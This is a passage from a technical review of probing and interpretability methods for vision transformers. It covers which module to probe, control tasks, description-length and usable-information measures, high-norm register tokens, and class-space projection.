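| First MLP layer (FC1) | 0.4 |
| MLP activation (Act) | 64.8 |
| Second MLP layer (FC2) | 2.2 |
| Second residual sum (RC2) | 5.9 |

Finding the best site requires probing all of them and comparing the test results, so Odonnat and colleagues also tried a fixed rule of always probing the MLP activation in the last block. This rule beat probing the final residual stream in 63.7% of the 270 pairs and recovered 41.9% of the best possible gain on average. Probing the residual stream at its best block recovered 31.9%, and probing the MLP activation at its best block recovered 78.1%. The figures for the fixed rule are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose it after seeing which module won on the same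 models and datasets.

The average gains from the fixed rule are small. In the models with 307 million parameters, they were 2.3 points for the supervised ViT, 1.3 for DINOv2, 0.7 for AIMv2 and 0.4 for DINOv3. The rule lowered average accuracy in three of the four DINOv3 models and in the supervised ViT-B, where accuracy fell from 61.8% to 55.2%. The best MLP activations in the supervised ViT-B are in the middle blocks.

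*Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found this. It probed a single supervised ViT-B on 11 datasets, using the class token instead of averaged patches, and compared each module at its best block. The MLP activation did best on seven datasets, namely five versions of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with heavy noise, blur or other corruption, and collections of clip art and sketches. On clean CIFAR-10 and the flower and pet datasets, it was the worst of the eight modules, five to seven points behind the best. The MLP's output, FC2, was the worst on the other eight datasets.

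### Does the best site depend on how unfamiliar the images are?

Both studies conclude that the choice of site matters more when the new images differ from those the model trained on. In the larger study, Odonnat and colleagues defined a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error of probes on the final residual stream. The best possible gain rose with this difficulty (rank correlation 0.87).

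Part of that correlation arises because a probe that already gets 99.6% right can gain at most 0.4 points. Measuring the share of errors removed corrects for this. In the supervised ViT-L, the best site removed 53% of the errors on flowers (accuracy rose from 89.9% to 95.3%), but only 7% on quick drawings (43.5% to 47.6%) and 3% on the cell images (2.1% to 4.8%). By this measure, the benefit in these examples shrinks as the task gets harder.

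Two further experiments are better evidence because they don't rely only on the size of the gain. In one, the researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best site moved to earlier blocks. In the other, which appears in both studies, they probed the residual stream of a ViT-B before and after fine-tuning it on each dataset. On noisy images, accuracy peaked in the middle of the network before fine-tuning but rose up to the last block afterwards. This fits the explanation that late blocks specialise in the images and labels they trained on. The fine-tuning experiment is a weak test of that explanation, however, because fine-tuning directly trains the last block to separate the same classes as the probe.

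The gain was also smaller in model families that had processed more tokens in training. The best site removed 15.7% of errors in the ViT family and 7.6% in DINOv3. Odonnat and colleagues note that the families differ in many other ways, so training scale may not be the reason.

### Do these results mean that MLPs encode more?

The site that won in 64.8% of pairs lies inside the MLP. FC2, the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream, won in 2.2% of pairs, slightly less often than the attention output at 7.4%. The 64.8% therefore doesn't show that MLPs hold more information about images than attention layers do.

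The difference between Act and FC2 follows largely from the architecture. FC2 is the activation multiplied by $W_2$, so any linear readout of FC2 is also a linear readout of Act, but the reverse is not true because $W_2$ discards most of the activation's dimensions. A probe on Act can therefore succeed by using information that the rest of the model never receives.

Width is another possible explanation, because Act is usually four times as wide as the residual stream. Odonnat and colleagues checked this with FC1, which has the same width as Act but comes before the non-linear function. They compared the sites in the last block of the models with 307 million parameters, averaging over the 18 datasets:

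| Model | Residual stream, RC2 (%) | First MLP layer, FC1 (%) | MLP activation, Act (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

FC1 did worse than the residual stream in all four models, so more coordinates alone are not enough to improve a probe. This makes it unlikely that Act does better just because a fixed penalty constrains the probe less at a wide site. But FC1 is a linear function of LN2, so in a ViT-L its 4,096 coordinates are combinations of only 1,024 numbers and allow no linear readout that LN2 did not already allow. Act's 4,096 coordinates are not limited in this way. Act may therefore do better because of what its neurons learned or because any wide non-linear layer would help a linear probe, and the FC1 control does not separate these explanations.

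Comparing FC1 with LN2 also shows how much the score can change when the available information does not. The two sites allow the same linear readouts unless $W_1$ loses some directions, which is unlikely for a matrix that expands its input fourfold. Yet in the March study, the best accuracy on clip art was 45.7% for FC1 and 48.4% for LN2. Evidently, the penalty and the scaling of the coordinates can alone produce a difference of 2.6 points. The average gains from the fixed rule in the four models with 307 million parameters are all smaller than that, although they come from more datasets and a different protocol.

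Language models provide some evidence against a pure width effect. Their MLP activations are also several times wider than the residual stream, but when Odonnat and colleagues probed nine language models, LN2 was the best site in eight and Act in none. But those probes were trained on only 8 to 16 texts per label, which puts a wide site at a disadvantage.

Averaging the patch tokens also favours sites after a non-linear function. Suppose a neuron's input is +1 on half of the patches and −1 on the rest in one image, and 0 on every patch in another. The average is 0 for both images, so no probe on the averaged FC1 can use this neuron to tell them apart. GELU turns +1 into about 0.84 and −1 into about −0.16 but leaves 0 unchanged, so the averages after it are about 0.34 and 0. Averaging after GELU can therefore preserve information about how a feature varies across the image that averaging before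 it removes. This may partly explain why Act beats FC1, but it can't fully explain the result in the supervised ViT-B, because Act also won on seven datasets with probes on the class token, which involve no averaging.

The way supervised ViTs are trained probably also weakens the baseline, the averaged final residual stream. These models train through the class token alone, and nothing the last block writes on patch tokens can reach that token, so training didn't make those additions useful. Neither study tests whether this weakens the baseline, but the ViT-H, the largest supervised model, did have a lower average baseline (60.4%) than the ViT-B (61.8%). However, the activations in the last block's MLP also get no training signal on patch tokens, which may explain why the fixed rule does so badly in the ViT-B. The missing signal also can't explain the gains in AIMv2, which has no class token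 and so has to train through its patches. There the fixed rule still raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points in all four models.

### More accessible information

Probe accuracy often rises with depth, and this too can look as if the network were adding information about the image. It cannot do that. All activations at a site, taken together, are a function f of the image X, and no function of X can carry more information about a property Y than X itself does:

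$$I(Y;f(X))\le I(Y;X)$$

Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing the other variable. The part of the information available to a linear readout can still increase.

For example, suppose a token holds the colours of two neighbouring patches as numbers a and b, each +1 for red and −1 for blue, and all four combinations are equally common. The property is whether the colours match. The token determines the answer, but the best logistic probe on (a, b) gives both answers a probability of 50% every time. Now let an MLP compute two neurons, max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b). Their sum is 2 if the colours match and 0 if they don't, so a probe on the neurons is always right, even though the token holds one bit of information about the property both before and after the MLP.

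*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports an example from outside vision. On three constructed tasks, the first layer of PatchTST, a forecasting model, raised linear probe scores by 26.7 points, with 20.3 from the MLP and 6.4 from attention. A non-linear probe was already at its ceiling on the embeddings, before the first layer. The whole gain therefore came from making information already in the embeddings easier for a linear probe to read.

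The inequality applies to all the tokens at a site together. A single token can still gain information about the image, because attention copies information into it from other tokens. An average over tokens can also gain information, as the GELU example showed.

### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can compute a property by itself from almost any representation that preserves the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk for language models. They took a task such as labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech and built a twin of it with meaningless labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on the twin only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's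 selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\mathrm{acc}_{task}-\mathrm{acc}_{control}$$

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the dominance of transformers.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

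All three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help, but a stronger weight penalty and fewer training examples did, at least for some settings. Ranking sites by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer. A wide site such as the MLP activation might also make memorisation easier, so a comparison of modules would be more convincing if it reported selectivity alongside accuracy.

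Later work disputes what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is best solved with a lookup table and doesn't resemble real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a language model with random weights and found much lower control accuracy than on the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so low selectivity may just mean that the representation identifies words very well.

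Images present a further difficulty because they have no obvious counterpart to a word that recurs in training and test data. If every image gets its own random label, even the most powerful probe can only guess on new images, so control accuracy is close to chance for every probe and doesn't measure its capacity. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, assigns a random answer to each question and takes the selectivity of more than 25 points as evidence that the probes' accuracy doesn't come from the probes themselves. That doesn't follow if the probes are tested on new questions. The time-series study acknowledges that its random labels do not measure probe capacity, and its gain in selectivity matched its gain in raw accuracy to within 0.01 points. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports control accuracy of about 10% for coarse object classification from the visual representations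 of LLaVA-NeXT, which is reassuring only if memorising labels could have raised it.

A useful control for images needs a category that recurs. In synthetic scenes with 256 combinations of shape and colour, one could give each combination a random label and place it at new positions in the test images. With photographs, one could assign each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to one of ten arbitrary groups and see how well the probe learns the groups.

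High selectivity shows that a probe did not succeed by memorising, but the same probe might be just as selective when trained on the pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reads more into high selectivity, taking it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

### Description length

A probe can reach the same accuracy at two sites but need 100 training images at one and 10,000 at the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that accounts for this difference. The score is the length, in bits, of a compressed message that gives the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, because a label to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send.

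In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for K classes. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. *EigenNoise* (2022), which applies the method to word vectors, writes the total as

$$L^{online}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

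where S is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe after i blocks.

Suppose 1,000 images each have one of four possible labels. Encoding the labels without a probe would take 2,000 bits, and the first 100 take 200 bits. At site A, the probe then assigns each correct label a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.15 bits per label. The other 900 labels therefore take 137 bits, for a total of 337. At site B, the probe assigns the correct label a probability of only 0.5 for the next 300 images, which take 300 bits, and 0.9 for the last 600, which take 91. The total is 591 bits. Testing only the final probes would show no difference between the sites.

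This score would suit a comparison of Act with narrower sites. If a probe on 4,096 coordinates needs more images before it predicts well, its poor early predictions raise the total. The score still depends on the type of probe and its settings, because Alice and Bob have to agree on them in advance.

### Usable and conditional information

Xu and colleagues gave a formal account of accessibility in 2020, under the name of usable information. One first chooses a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach, and usable information is the amount by which knowing the activations H lowers it:

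$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[H](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H)$$

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor sees no activations. If the family contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, which processing can't increase. With a restricted family, processing can increase usable information. In the two-colour example, the MLP raises it from 0 bits to 1 bit for a linear probe.

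Researchers estimate the second term from the probe's loss on new images, so a badly calibrated probe makes the estimated information too low. In *Cosine Misleads*, all the probes predicted the answers to four-choice questions well above chance. But for three of the five model variants, their loss was higher than that of a predictor that ignores the activations and always gives the overall frequencies of the answers, so the estimated information was zero. For the other two, it was only 0.12 and 0.15 nats. Such probes are often right but too confident when they are wrong.

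Usable information for a site doesn't yet show what a component contributed. A component adds to what is already on the token, so its output may be uninformative alone and still supply the missing piece. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, measures the addition:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,H)$$

B is a baseline representation. Two probes estimate the two terms, one trained on B with zeros in place of H and the other on B concatenated with H.

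For example, suppose an image shows one to four objects, all equally likely, and a linear probe on the MLP's input at LN2 can recover only whether there are more than two. One MLP writes whether the number is even, and another repeats whether it is more than two. A probe on either MLP's output alone finds 1 bit of usable information and gets half of the counts right. With LN2 as the baseline, the conditional information is 1 bit for the first MLP, because its output and LN2 together determine the count, and 0 for the second. For an MLP, conditioning on LN2 comes close to testing whether it computed the property. For an attention head, B should also include the tokens that the head attends to.

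The table of winning modules therefore doesn't show how much each module adds to its input, since the module with the highest accuracy of all eight can add nothing and the one with the lowest can add the decisive part.

### Networks with random weights

A simpler check is to run the same probe on the same architecture before any training and subtract:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{acc}_{trained}-\mathrm{acc}_{random}$$

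A random network still passes on much of what is in the image, and its wide non-linear layers can make some of it easier to read. If the number of objects correlates with the number of dark patches, for instance, a probe on a random network may guess the count fairly well. The difference Δ shows what training contributed. Hewitt and Liang recommend using selectivity alongside such baselines, not in place of them, because a control task tests the probe's ability to memorise, while a random network tests what the architecture and the pixels contribute.

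Randomising a single layer would reveal more about the MLP activations than FC1 can. One would keep the trained network up to LN2, replace $W_1$ with a random matrix of the same size and scale, apply GELU, average over patches and fit the probe. This random layer has the same width, non-linear function and averaging as the trained one. If it scored as well as the trained activation, the 64.8% would reflect properties of the readout. If the trained activation scored clearly better, that would be good evidence that the MLP's learned neurons pick out useful features.

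### When the probe fails

Chance-level accuracy shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, can't read the property from the chosen vector. The vector may still encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't use, as with the matching colours before the MLP. The property may also be encoded in tokens that the researcher left out or averaged with others. Or the regularisation penalty may have been too strong, or the training images too few.

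A low probe score is hard to interpret. In the study by Odonnat and colleagues, the cell images fall into 1,139 classes with about 36 training images each. The probe on the final residual stream of the supervised ViT-L had an accuracy of 2.1%. That is far above the 0.09% expected from guessing, so the stream holds some relevant information, but the low score could mean either that the rest is missing or that 36 images per class are too few to find it. Accuracy at the best site in the same model was 4.8%.

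Researchers can narrow down why a linear probe failed by running further probes. If the same probe, with the same settings and number of images, succeeds at another site, the data and labels are adequate. If a non-linear probe succeeds where the linear one failed, the information is present but not linearly accessible. If a non-linear probe with access to all tokens also fails, and its accuracy no longer improves with more data, the most plausible explanation is that the information is absent, though this is not certain.

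A linear probe's failure is most informative at the normalised class token after the last block, because the model's own classifier is also linear. If no linear readout can recover the count there, even with ample data, then no class score can simply be the count. Failure at an earlier site is much less informative, because the components that follow are not linear.

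## What do the class token, patch tokens and high-norm tokens each hold?

Many probes read the average of an image's patch tokens, so they can show that a site holds a property but not which tokens hold it. Suppose that one direction in the residual stream stands for "dog", and that the average of 196 patch tokens has a projection of 0.1 onto it. The probe receives the same average whether every token has a projection of 0.1 or four tokens have a projection of 4.9 and the others have none.

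A per-token analysis fits separate probes to the class token and to individual patch tokens at each depth. Some probes predict local targets, such as a patch's position in the grid or its pixel values, and others predict a global target, usually the class of the image. If a patch token holds only information about its own patch, local probes should do well on it, and a class probe should do only as well as one patch allows. Poor local results and a class probe that exceeds this limit suggest that the token has lost its local information and collected information from the whole image.

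### Class token and patch tokens at different depths

In 2021, Raghu and colleagues trained linear probes on two versions of a ViT-B/32. One had a class token, and the other averaged its final patch tokens and classified the average. They fitted a probe to each token position at each layer, using ten training images per ImageNet class, and averaged the accuracies over positions. In the late layers, probes on patch tokens had low accuracy in the class-token model but high accuracy in the average-pooling model. In the last layers of the average-pooling model, a probe on a single token was about as accurate as one on all the tokens pooled together.

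They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the final patch tokens with the pixels in each image patch. CKA computes how similar every pair of images is under one set of vectors, does the same for a second set, and measures how closely the two sets of similarities match. In the class-token model, tokens from the interior of the image best matched the pixels of their own patch, while tokens at the edge also matched other edge patches. In the average-pooling model, tokens matched their own locations much less closely.

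The difference probably comes from training. Average pooling uses every final patch token in the prediction, so training pushes each of them towards the image's class. In the class-token model, only the class token has to represent the class. Two models with almost the same architecture can therefore differ in whether their late patch tokens hold the image's class, depending on the training setup.

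Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, compared token types within a CLIP ViT-L/14. In the middle layers, a linear probe for ImageNet classes did worse on the class token than on the mean of about 250 ordinary patch tokens. In the last layers, it did better on the class token. This fits the finding that CLIP's last four attention layers write most of the information in its output that is needed for classification. Because the probe used the mean of the patch tokens, the middle-layer result shows that they hold more accessible class information together than the class token does, but not that any single patch token does.

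Class and patch tokens also occupy different parts of the vector space, particularly at the input to attention. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between the two types before and after each layer of a DINOv2 ViT-L. The normalisation before attention reduced the similarity sharply, to around zero or below, while patch tokens stayed similar to one another. This drop was largest in the first blocks and near the end of the network.

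Normalisation uses the same learned scales for every token, so it can separate class tokens from patch tokens only if they differ in which coordinates are large. For example, suppose the class token is (10, 3, 0) and a patch token is (10, 0, 3), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.92. Ignoring the shift that normalisation also applies, learned scales of (0.1, 1, 1) change the tokens to (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and their similarity falls to 0.1. Marouani and colleagues found coordinates that were large in only one type of token, and the two types shared fewer large coordinates in deeper blocks.

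They then trained models with separate normalisation layers for the two types. With linear probes on patch tokens, the average score for segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, rose from 64.5 to 65.6. Separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the blocks raised it further to 66.6. Separate MLPs in those blocks gave only 65.2, so the benefit seems to come from what attention receives. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (85.4% to 85.2% with both changes). The separation means that a linear probe fitted to patch tokens may fail on the class token simply because the same information lies along different directions there.

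### High-norm tokens

In many models, a few patch tokens have much larger norms than the others. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often on empty background. The tokens at these spots had roughly ten times the norm of the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-g, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, and a small separate group was far above that. They therefore called a token high-norm if its norm exceeded 150, which applied to 2.37% of tokens. They chose this cutoff by eye, and it differs between models.

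High-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of the training. They mostly stood for patches that looked very similar to their four neighbours. Darcet and colleagues compared them with other tokens on local and global targets:

| Token in DINOv2 ViT-g | Exact position (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet (%) | Aircraft types (%) | Car models (%) | Textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
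| Class token | – | – | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 85.2 |
| One ordinary patch token | 41.7 | 18.38 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 63.1 |
| One high-norm token | 22.8 | 25.23 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

A random ordinary token contains little information about the model of a car or aircraft, but a high-norm token contains almost as much as the class token. High-norm tokens usually correspond to patches of background, so that information must have come from elsewhere in the image.

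The evidence that these tokens lost their local content is less secure, because Darcet and colleagues fitted one position probe and one reconstruction probe for all patch tokens. If the training tokens had the natural proportions, about 98% of them were ordinary. High-norm tokens might store position along different directions, which a probe fitted mostly to ordinary tokens would miss. Separate probes for each type, as in the classification test, would be fairer. The high pixel error is still surprising, because uniform patches should be easy to reconstruct.

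High-norm tokens also distort averages. If 2.37% of the tokens have ten times the norm of the others, they account for about a fifth of the summed norm. A probe on averaged patch tokens may therefore succeed largely because of a few background tokens.

Darcet and colleagues suggested that large models reuse redundant patches to store, process and retrieve global information. To test this, they trained models with extra input tokens, called registers, which the models could use freely, and discarded these tokens at the output. High-norm patch tokens disappeared from DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and the supervised DeiT-III. One register was enough to remove the bright spots. ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same. On one benchmark, the score of a method that finds objects by comparing patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, with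 OpenCLIP.

### The neurons that create them

The probe scores show what high-norm tokens contain, but not how they arise. To find the component responsible, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, recorded the largest patch-token norm after every attention layer and MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. This norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6 in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and at the MLP of layer 17 in a DINOv2 ViT-L. The class token's attention to these patches rose only afterwards. In each of these MLPs, a few neurons (fewer than 10 in the OpenCLIP model and fewer than 25 in the DINOv2 model) had consistently high activations on the highest-norm token.

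They then searched for such "register neurons" automatically. For neuron n in layer ℓ, they averaged its activation a over the set $O_i$ of high-norm positions in image $I_i$, and then over M images:

$$\bar a_{\ell,n}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}a_{\ell,n}(I_i,p)$$

In OpenCLIP, they kept the ten neurons with the highest averages in layers 0 to 5, which have about 18,000 neurons in total. In DINOv2, they kept 45 from layers up to 17. The intervention has three steps:

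1. Choose the token that should become high-norm.
2. For each register neuron, find its highest activation on any token of the image and copy it to the chosen token.
3. Set the neuron to zero on all other tokens, and let the rest of the model run.

The chosen patch then became the high-norm token and attracted the class token's attention, while the original high-norm tokens became ordinary. Jiang and colleagues could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. When they did the same with equally many random neurons from the same layers, the high-norm tokens didn't move. Giving random neurons the high activations of the register neurons didn't move them either, so moving the tokens requires the directions that register neurons write.

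This shows, much more strongly than a correlation between neuron activations and token norm would, that a small set of MLP neurons determines which token becomes high-norm. Most of that token's content evidently comes through attention. Jiang and colleagues also moved the high activations to an extra token that started as a vector of zeros. In DINOv2 ViT-L, a probe on this token classified ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy, the same as for the original high-norm tokens. The class token reached 85.6%, and a patch token from the centre of the image 73.3%. Apart from the 45 moved activations, everything image-specific on the extra token must have arrived through attention, because MLPs cannot fetch information from other tokens. A further control would be to probe the same extra token without the moved activations, since any token that attends to the whole image may pick up its class.

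### Does the model use the global information?

Setting the register neurons to zero on all tokens lowered OpenCLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, whereas moving their activations to the extra token left it at 71.3%. This shows that the model depends on having a high-norm token somewhere, but not that it gets the image's class from that token.

A simpler possibility is that high-norm tokens act as attention sinks. Attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and a sink is a token that absorbs it. According to Jiang and colleagues, an attention bias can replace the high-norm token. This bias is an extra key and value that are the same for every image, so it cannot store anything about a particular image. Marouani and colleagues trained most of their models with such a bias for the same purpose. If a constant can absorb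 this weight, the global information on the high-norm token may be largely a by-product.

Lu and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced sink tokens with nearby ordinary tokens in the final layers of CLIP. The share of captions for which the right image ranked first rose from 35.3% to 37.5%. If CLIP's final layers depended on the information in those tokens, that share should have fallen. So there is good evidence that high-norm tokens hold global information, but little evidence that the model retrieves it.

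Ablating single tokens would not settle the question either. A CLIP ViT-L/14 usually has two or three high-norm tokens per image. When Lu and colleagues masked the strongest one in the middle layers, where these tokens form, another token grew in its place, and this continued as they masked more. Such replacement can hide a token's essential role, just as self-repair can hide that of an ablated component.

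### Which models have them?

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the probes on six models. They counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm, even in DINOv2-S, which has no distinct group of such tokens. The table gives the score for ordinary tokens first and for high-norm tokens second. Pixel errors are comparable only within a row.

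| Model | Exact position (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

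High-norm tokens show both the classification advantage and the higher pixel error in DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. The classification advantage nearly vanishes in DINOv2-S, as expected. The loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-G. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe placed high-norm tokens exactly right more often than ordinary tokens, but its average error was larger for them (6.4 patches against 3.9). Ordinary tokens in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M contain so little recoverable position information that there may not be much to lose.

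The pattern does not hold in Swin and PVT, which are hierarchical models that reduce the number of tokens as depth increases. In Swin-S, high-norm tokens were slightly better for predicting both pixels and class. In PVT-b2, they were worse for both, but the probe found their position every time. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that these tokens preserve coarse spatial structure. Alternatively, PVT's high-norm token may appear at the same place in every image, in which case the probe only has to recognise that a token is high-norm.

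Model size alone does not explain which models have high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III also have them, and the original DINO has none.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also object that a bright spot in an attention map is not always a high-norm token. In DINOv2-L, for example, some patches attract a lot of attention but have an unremarkable norm at the output. But they measured norms only after the last block. Jiang and colleagues found that the norms of this model's highest-norm tokens shrink in that block, and used the block before it to identify them. Some of the apparent mismatch may therefore come from measuring after the last block.

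### A token's place and its content

A high-norm token at a patch of sky may hold information about the car below it, and very small changes to the input can affect which patch takes on this role. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, cut two crops from the same image, shifted by one patch both horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, and only their position embeddings and a strip of the image at the crop's edge differ. Yet the high-norm tokens often moved to other patches. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the class token's attention to high-norm tokens moved by an average of 4.4 patches relative to the image content, compared with 1.3 patches for its attention to other tokens.

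Ro and colleagues used the same shift to sort the features of sparse autoencoders they had trained on the patch tokens of CLIP's last layer. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and measured how far its activation moved between the two crops. They call a feature "local" if its activation stays in place and "global" if it moves. In the ViT-B/16, 17,329 features were local and 7,247 were global. The total activation of the global features averaged 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on other tokens.

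They then removed one group at a time from the patch tokens and trained new probes. In the ViT-B/16, removing the local group lowered the segmentation score from 25.9 to 11.7 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%. Removing the global group barely changed either result (26.0 and 75.5%). The local group is more than twice as large as the global group, which may explain part of the difference, but local features clearly matter for segmentation.

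It is less clear that the other features hold information about the whole image. Removing them slightly improved classification in all three CLIP models that Ro and colleagues tested. A feature that only marks a token as an attention sink would also move between crops, even though it holds nothing about the scene. On the other hand, removing the local group from a ViT-L/14 with larger input images raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so what remained was enough to classify the image. The score measures how stable a feature's location is, and probably only some of the features that move carry global content.

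Jiang and colleagues showed that a token can also stop conveying what is in its patch. They used photographs with a misleading word written on the object, which made CLIP choose the written word in 50.5% of cases. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches with the text, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as after painting over the text (7.6%), so the word had almost no influence on the output.

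This affects any method that locates information in the image by the token that holds it, including heatmaps of token contributions in CLIP. Background tokens are also not a neutral control in patching or ablation, since replacing them may remove information about the object. Researchers can check for this by plotting token norms at every block and analyzing high-norm tokens separately. They can also repeat the analysis on an image shifted by one patch, because information about a patch should move with its pixels.

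## Can a token be read by projecting it onto the model's own classes?

Class-space projection takes a token from anywhere in the network and applies the model's own final classifier to it. In a supervised ViT, the classifier is a matrix E with one row per class, so the scores of token i after block b are

$$p_i^b = E\,x_i^b$$

Each row of E is a direction in the residual stream, and a token gets a high score for "dog" if it points along the dog row. If the model normalises the class token before classifying it, researchers usually normalise the projected token the same way. For CLIP, they apply the matrix P instead of E and compare the result with a text vector.

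The method comes from research on language models, where it is usually called the logit lens. Its main appeal is that it needs no training. Unlike a linear probe, it uses only the directions from which the model computes its answer. It also takes little compute. Fitting a probe to every token position after every block of a ViT-L/16 means training 4,728 classifiers, while the projection needs one run per image.

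The projection has a clear meaning for the class token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes it as running the model with the later blocks' additions set to zero. Apart from the normalisation, the result is the sum of all direct contributions up to the block where the token is read. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the projection to find the layer at which the correct class first gets the highest score. In most supervised ViTs, the classifier never receives patch tokens, so its directions are not guaranteed to mean anything for them.

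### Class scores on patch tokens

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tested this on seven supervised ViTs, with five images per class. They sorted the classes by their scores on a token and calculated the token's class identifiability:

$$r = 1-\frac{\text{position of the correct class}}{|C|}$$

|C| is the number of classes, and positions count from 0. With 1,000 classes, a token that ranks the correct class fifth has an r of 0.996. The identifiability rate is the share of tokens with r = 1, meaning that they rank the correct class first.

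In the last block, 60.73% of patch tokens pointed to the right class in a ViT-B/32, 67.04% in a ViT-B/16 and 72.58% in a ViT-L/16. The lowest rate, 52.09%, came from a model that classifies the average of its patch tokens. That average can point to the right class even if half of the tokens don't.

In the ViT-B/32, 95.58% of images had at least one patch token that ranked the correct class first, although the model classified only 81.71% of images correctly. Vilas and colleagues infer that the model keeps some information about the correct class even in images it misclassifies. However, the criterion is easy to meet because only one token per image has to rank the correct class first. If the tokens' top-ranked classes are split between a few plausible ones, the correct class will often be among them.

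The scores of patch tokens depend on attention between patches. Setting all attention weights between different patches of the ViT-B/32 to zero lowered the identifiability rate from 60.73% to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Cutting the patches' attention to the class token had no effect. A single patch may still contain evidence of the class, since Murphy's model, trained without attention layers, classified most images correctly. The ViT-B/32 was trained with attention, so removing it gave the model's blocks unfamiliar input.

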